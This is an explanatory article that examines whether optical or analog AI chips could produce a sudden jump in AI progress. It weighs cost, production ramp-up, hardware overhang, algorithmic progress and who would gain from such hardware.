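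Training is harder for analog machines than inference (running a trained model). The standard training method sends error signals backwards through the network, and small defects in analog parts distort those signals. Researchers have proposed other methods that avoid this, but Microsoft still trained its networks digitally. This may not matter much for a company that serves many users, since inference can account for more than 90% of total energy and cost. It matters more if the new hardware is meant to train a more capable AI.

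Even copying a finished model can be difficult. No two analog chips are quite alike, so Ulmann and colleagues say that a network needs training, or at least fine-tuning, on the particular machine that will run it. It may need this again if the cells later drift. Bostrom's idea of a hardware overhang relies on an owner quickly copying one program onto many machines. The two optical processors suggest that copying can be easier. Microsoft's ran digitally trained weights without further calibration, though only 256 at a time, and Lightmatter's ran standard models without retraining.

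### From energy savings to cheaper computation

These studies measure speed, accuracy and energy. None compares a new machine with a GPU on computation per dollar, which the takeoff argument depends on.

Electricity made up about a tenth of the total cost in the earlier example of a $30,000 chip, so even a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency would let each dollar buy only about 11% more computation. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, that is about three months of progress.

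Energy's share of the cost may be even smaller. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy made up 2–6% of the total cost, including staff, of developing leading models such as GPT-4. By that estimate, free electricity would have saved the developers at most 6%.

Energy efficiency matters much more where a company cannot get enough power. Ignoring cooling, a site with a supply of 100 megawatts can run 100,000 chips that draw one kilowatt each. At $30,000 per chip, they cost $3 billion. If a new chip had the same speed and price but drew only 100 watts, the site could run a million of them and do ten times as much computation, though the price of a chip would not have changed. But the owner would need $30 billion and a supplier able to make a million chips, so money or manufacturing would become the limit.

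Optical chips may also be expensive to make, because their components are large. Physics World reports that each of Lightmatter's four optical cores measures 14 by 25 millimetres and has 128 × 128 computing units. Each unit therefore takes up about 0.02 square millimetres, including its share of the control circuits. The memory cell in the simulated attention chip takes up one millionth of a square millimetre, about 20,000 times less. An optical unit can partly compensate by working faster and handling several colours of light at once, but the manufacturer still has to pay for the extra area.

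### Could forecasts based on GPUs miss a jump?

Some researchers who track AI hardware argue that GPU trends are becoming a poor guide. The usual measures are peak FLOP/s and the speed of the connection to separate memory chips. Groq's AI chip has no separate high-speed memory. It keeps the weights in memory on the chip itself and moves data about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200. A forecast based on the usual memory measure would miss this design, which Nvidia paid $20 billion to license.

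Peak figures also overstate a chip's useful output. In well-run training, GPUs typically achieve 35–50% of their peak, so better software and networking could double or triple useful output without any new chip. As more designs compete, each with its own bottleneck, removing one bottleneck could cause a sudden improvement that couldn't be predicted from GPU trends.

The same researchers expect GPUs to remain dominant until about 2028, so they do not expect GPU-based forecasts to be very inaccurate before then. Most of their examples are digital silicon chips that arrange memory and processors differently. These examples are good evidence that AI hardware is becoming more varied, but weaker evidence that a new computing paradigm is close.

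Physics leaves room for large improvements. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that digital silicon could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as the processors of that time. A more basic limit, Landauer's principle, sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Microsoft's projected optical computer would use 2 × 10^−15 joules per operation, some 700,000 times as much, although an 8-bit operation involves many bits. (A machine that never erased information could in principle go below Landauer's limit.)

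Farmakidis and colleagues cite a potential 100- to 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency and computing density from optical chips. They also point to a limit on designs that give each input its own combination of light properties. With 100 colours, four beam shapes and two polarizations, one detector could add at most 800 inputs.

Chen and colleagues set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, through changes to models and software as well as chips. Reaching it would mean doubling efficiency every year, which would be very fast but need not involve a sudden jump.

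## Would a jump in hardware cause a jump in AI?

A chip with 100 times the price-performance of its rivals would add about two years of AI progress at the recent rate. Factories would need time to make enough of the chips, so AI might advance about twice as fast as usual for a year or two rather than jump suddenly. The effect could be larger if capability rose more steeply with computation than it has so far, if the extra computation also sped up AI research, or if only one developer had the chips.

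### From the laboratory to the installed base

Before a new device can affect AI, engineers have to design a complete chip around it, manufacturers have to learn to make it, and programmers have to adapt their software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), researchers at Forethought, who study the transition to advanced AI, estimate that fitting a new technology into existing chip factories takes months, producing a stock of chips takes many months more, and building a new factory takes years. Hardware that existing factories can't make would therefore take much longer to affect AI.

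Once the chip is on sale, its effect depends on how much of it customers can buy. Suppose it has 100 times the price-performance of other chips and takes a share f of a year's spending. The same budget then buys

(1 − f) + 100f = 1 + 99f

times as much computation as before. At a share of 1%, the computation bought that year doubles. At 10%, it rises almost eleven-fold.

Developers also keep using their existing chips, but the installed base is growing so fast that old chips would not hold back total computing capacity for long. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster because it also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The table shows the effect of adding the new chip to a year of 2.6-fold growth if nobody retires old chips.

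| New chip's share of the year's spending | Computation bought that year | Installed base at the end of the year | Equivalent in normal growth of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 times the usual | 1.6 times the usual | 6 months |
| 10% | 11 times | 7 times | 2 years |
| 50% | 51 times | 31 times | 3.6 years |
| 100% | 100 times | 62 times | 4.3 years |

How fast production grows therefore matters as much as how good the chip is. A chip that is 1,000 times better but accounts for 0.1% of spending has the same effect as one that is 100 times better and accounts for 1%.

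Established manufacturers can ramp up quickly. Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip, was bringing in most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, raised its shipments by about 65% in a single quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, because the newer chips were also more powerful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter across the industry grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

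All of these were digital chips from companies with working supply chains and existing customers, and a new paradigm would have neither. Suppose, generously, that it starts at 0.1% of spending and doubles its share every quarter. After nine months, each dollar would buy 1.8 times as much computation as it would have without the new chip. This would rise to 14 times after 21 months and 52 times after 27 months. The change would be extraordinary, but anyone who followed chip sales would see it coming more than a year ahead.

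Software could slow the ramp further. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often research papers mention each chip. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, still leads with 15,327 mentions, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 and 902 for the Blackwell chips. The most-mentioned chip from a start-up, Groq's, has 264. Academic papers lag behind the leading companies, but the counts suggest that few researchers have experience with new or less common chips.

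The price could also stay high while the chips were scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. In such a market, a company whose chip cost one hundredth as much to make could charge nearly as much as its rivals for the same amount of computation, and so keep most of the gain until production caught up.

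### How much capability would the computation buy?

Researchers often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain in hardware would equal two years of progress. Forethought also equates a trillionfold increase in effective compute with four advances the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, assuming the recent relationship between effective compute and capability holds. By that measure, a hundredfold increase would equal two-thirds of one such advance.

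In the steepest year of the ramp described above, computation per dollar rises about 12-fold on top of its normal growth. If training runs grew in proportion, effective compute would rise about 120-fold that year instead of tenfold. Capability has tended to follow the logarithm of computation, and on that scale a 120-fold rise is slightly more than double the usual yearly growth.

This estimate assumes that the relationship stays smooth. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* examines what happens if it doesn't. It is part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, a 2021 attempt to map the main disagreements about advanced AI in a single computer model. The project's researchers ask whether the hardware or the software will be ready last for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant information work.

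If hardware is the last ingredient to arrive, whether AI jumps depends on what it can do with slightly less hardware. The researchers give a deliberately simple example in which ten times as much computation takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on a test. The better model can plan a year ahead instead of a day, so it can run a company, whereas the smaller one can do little more than write news articles. The model's economic value jumps hugely, even though its test score rises exactly as the trend predicts.

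The researchers concede that nearly all the evidence comes from measures like the test score, and that people may not learn how usefulness grows with computation until AI is much closer to human level. Their model assigns each type of AI a fixed probability of a steep rise in usefulness. If such a rise does begin at some threshold, ordinary growth in computing would also cross it. New hardware would cross it sooner and could carry developers further past it before anyone had adjusted.

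The project's hardware model leaves little room for a jump in price-performance. It divides a project's budget by the cost of computation to find how much computation the project can buy. Computation per dollar grows at one uncertain rate until engineers can no longer shrink the features on flat silicon chips, and then at another. Optical computing, three-dimensional chips, specialized hardware and AI-led improvements could all contribute to the second rate. Growth has some chance of stopping each year, and Landauer's limit may cap it.

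The historical record of the 1940s mostly shows a change of rate, so this is a reasonable simplification. But the model has no one-off drop in cost and no production ramp, and it lets a project buy whatever its budget allows. It also leaves out quantum computing, differences in growth between new paradigms, and the possibility that specialized hardware helps some kinds of AI more than others. The researchers acknowledge that the model also can't represent feedback, such as higher spending on chips making them cheaper.

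### Spare hardware and sudden software

If software comes last, the hardware is already waiting for it, which is Bostrom's hardware overhang.

The project's researchers do not think an overhang is enough to cause a discontinuity, because slightly worse AIs would already be using the spare hardware. An overhang matters when something else causes a sudden jump in capability. The researchers' example is whole brain emulation, the attempt to copy a particular brain in software. An emulation that is 99% complete would probably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities, so finishing the emulation could produce a sudden advance, which spare hardware would greatly enlarge.

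A sudden arrival of hardware avoids the objection, since no earlier AI could have run on machines that didn't exist. But the machines would have to arrive faster than developers could put them to work, which is a hard condition to meet when demand already exceeds supply. If factories delivered the new chips over two years, companies would use each delivery for the AI they had at the time, leaving little idle hardware for a later breakthrough.

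New chips that arrive before human-level software join the existing stock of computing hardware. If they arrive afterwards, each delivery adds to the number of AIs that can do a person's work, and how fast production ramps up determines how quickly that number grows.

The quick expansion that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe relies on existing machines. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware in operation at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100 chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. Any one of these companies could therefore have increased its computing power several-fold by outbidding other users.

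### Computation or algorithms?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that recent AI progress has come more from better algorithms than from more computation, so a sudden supply of computation would probably speed up progress less than if computation had been the main driver. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 account of Anthropic's own progress, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 FLOP each to train.

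机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, also relays Kaplan's prediction that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, notes that Anthropic has confirmed that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply in the thread points out that the figure is only for "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more.

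Outside researchers have tried to break algorithmic progress down further. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of Anthropic's figure, so the split may be different at the frontier.

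The effects of computation and algorithms are also hard to separate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one method improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25 FLOP. Davidson is concerned that progress might slow if computation stopped growing, though he expects the effect to be small. The same logic implies that a sudden increase in computation would immediately make some existing algorithms more valuable, so AI could improve by more than the extra computation alone would produce.

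Research needs computation too. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers use it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to measure its contribution. The evaluation group METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more computation for its faster researchers, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. He uses a formula in which

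software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

With 100 times the computation and the same labour, the formula gives progress about eight times as fast, in which case the indirect effect on research would soon outweigh the two years gained directly. That figure is probably far too high for so large a change. As Tadepalli explains, without researchers there is nothing worth running, and a laboratory that suddenly had 100 times as many machines would soon run short of good experiments. AI that could do the research itself would remove much of that limit, so the same hardware would matter more once such AI existed.

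### Could AI bring in a new paradigm faster?

Forethought describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. Its figures are rough estimates from March 2025 that exclude the effects of human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | improves algorithms, data and training methods | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | a trillionfold |
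| Chip technology | designs better chips and chip-making equipment | months to adapt factories, many months to produce chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | builds and runs factories, using robots | years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, and finally chip production. It expects chip research to take longer than software research because it involves more varied tasks, relies on knowledge that experts pass on in person, and needs physical experiments. Automating chip research could bring large gains, since each past doubling of hardware research has led to roughly five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar.

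Forethought thinks current chip technology could improve by a factor of about 100, and that only hardware close to Landauer's limit would deliver the full millionfold gain. But improvements to current technology would tend to arrive sooner. Factories can often start making a new digital design immediately, whereas new chip-making machines must first be built and installed. Basic research on materials can take much longer, and so can developing algorithms for unfamiliar hardware. AI that designs chips would therefore probably improve digital silicon first, which would raise the standard that optical or analog machines have to beat.

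In Forethought's most rapid scenario, software alone improves at least a millionfold, mostly within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making hardware. A new computing paradigm might then arrive very quickly, but the takeoff would already have begun. New hardware would matter more in a second scenario, where software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls. Further progress would require better chips or more of them, so a new paradigm could restart it.

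*Modeling Transformative AI Risk* describes a similar route in which AIs do hardware research, the new hardware runs more AIs, and those AIs do more research. Total capability could grow explosively even if no single AI became more intelligent. This would require that hardware not become much harder to improve, and that research speed up as the number of AIs grew. The time needed to produce chips would limit the early rounds.

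### Who would gain?

Cheaper computation helps both leaders and followers, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and the price of computation falls a hundredfold. Many more organizations can then afford to train the same model, which now costs $1 million. Pilz and his colleagues call this the access effect. But a company that still has $100 million can use 100 times as much computation to train a better model, which they call the performance effect. The leading companies would therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, while older and possibly dangerous ones spread to many more people.

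That assumes everyone can buy the new hardware. If one developer kept the design to itself, only that developer would get the performance effect. If the chip took 10% of its budget, it could buy 11 times as much computation as a rival with the same budget. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk* predicts that a discontinuity would leave one project ahead of the others, and suggests that a leader that gains a lot from extra hardware could reinvest its profits to extend its lead.

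Google is a mild real-world example. It develops both AI models and its own chips, and in 2024 its TPU v6e offered about six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100. Yet Google has not gained a clear lead over its competitors. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on Epoch AI's capabilities index from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. Google's case is an imperfect test, because the company also rents its chips to other developers and a sixfold advantage is far smaller than a hundredfold one.

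Hardware available in only one country could also change the balance between countries. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If yearly chip spending is split in the same proportion, and only China can buy a new chip with 100 times better price-performance, China would need to spend just over 6% of its chip budget on that chip to buy as much new computing power as the United States.
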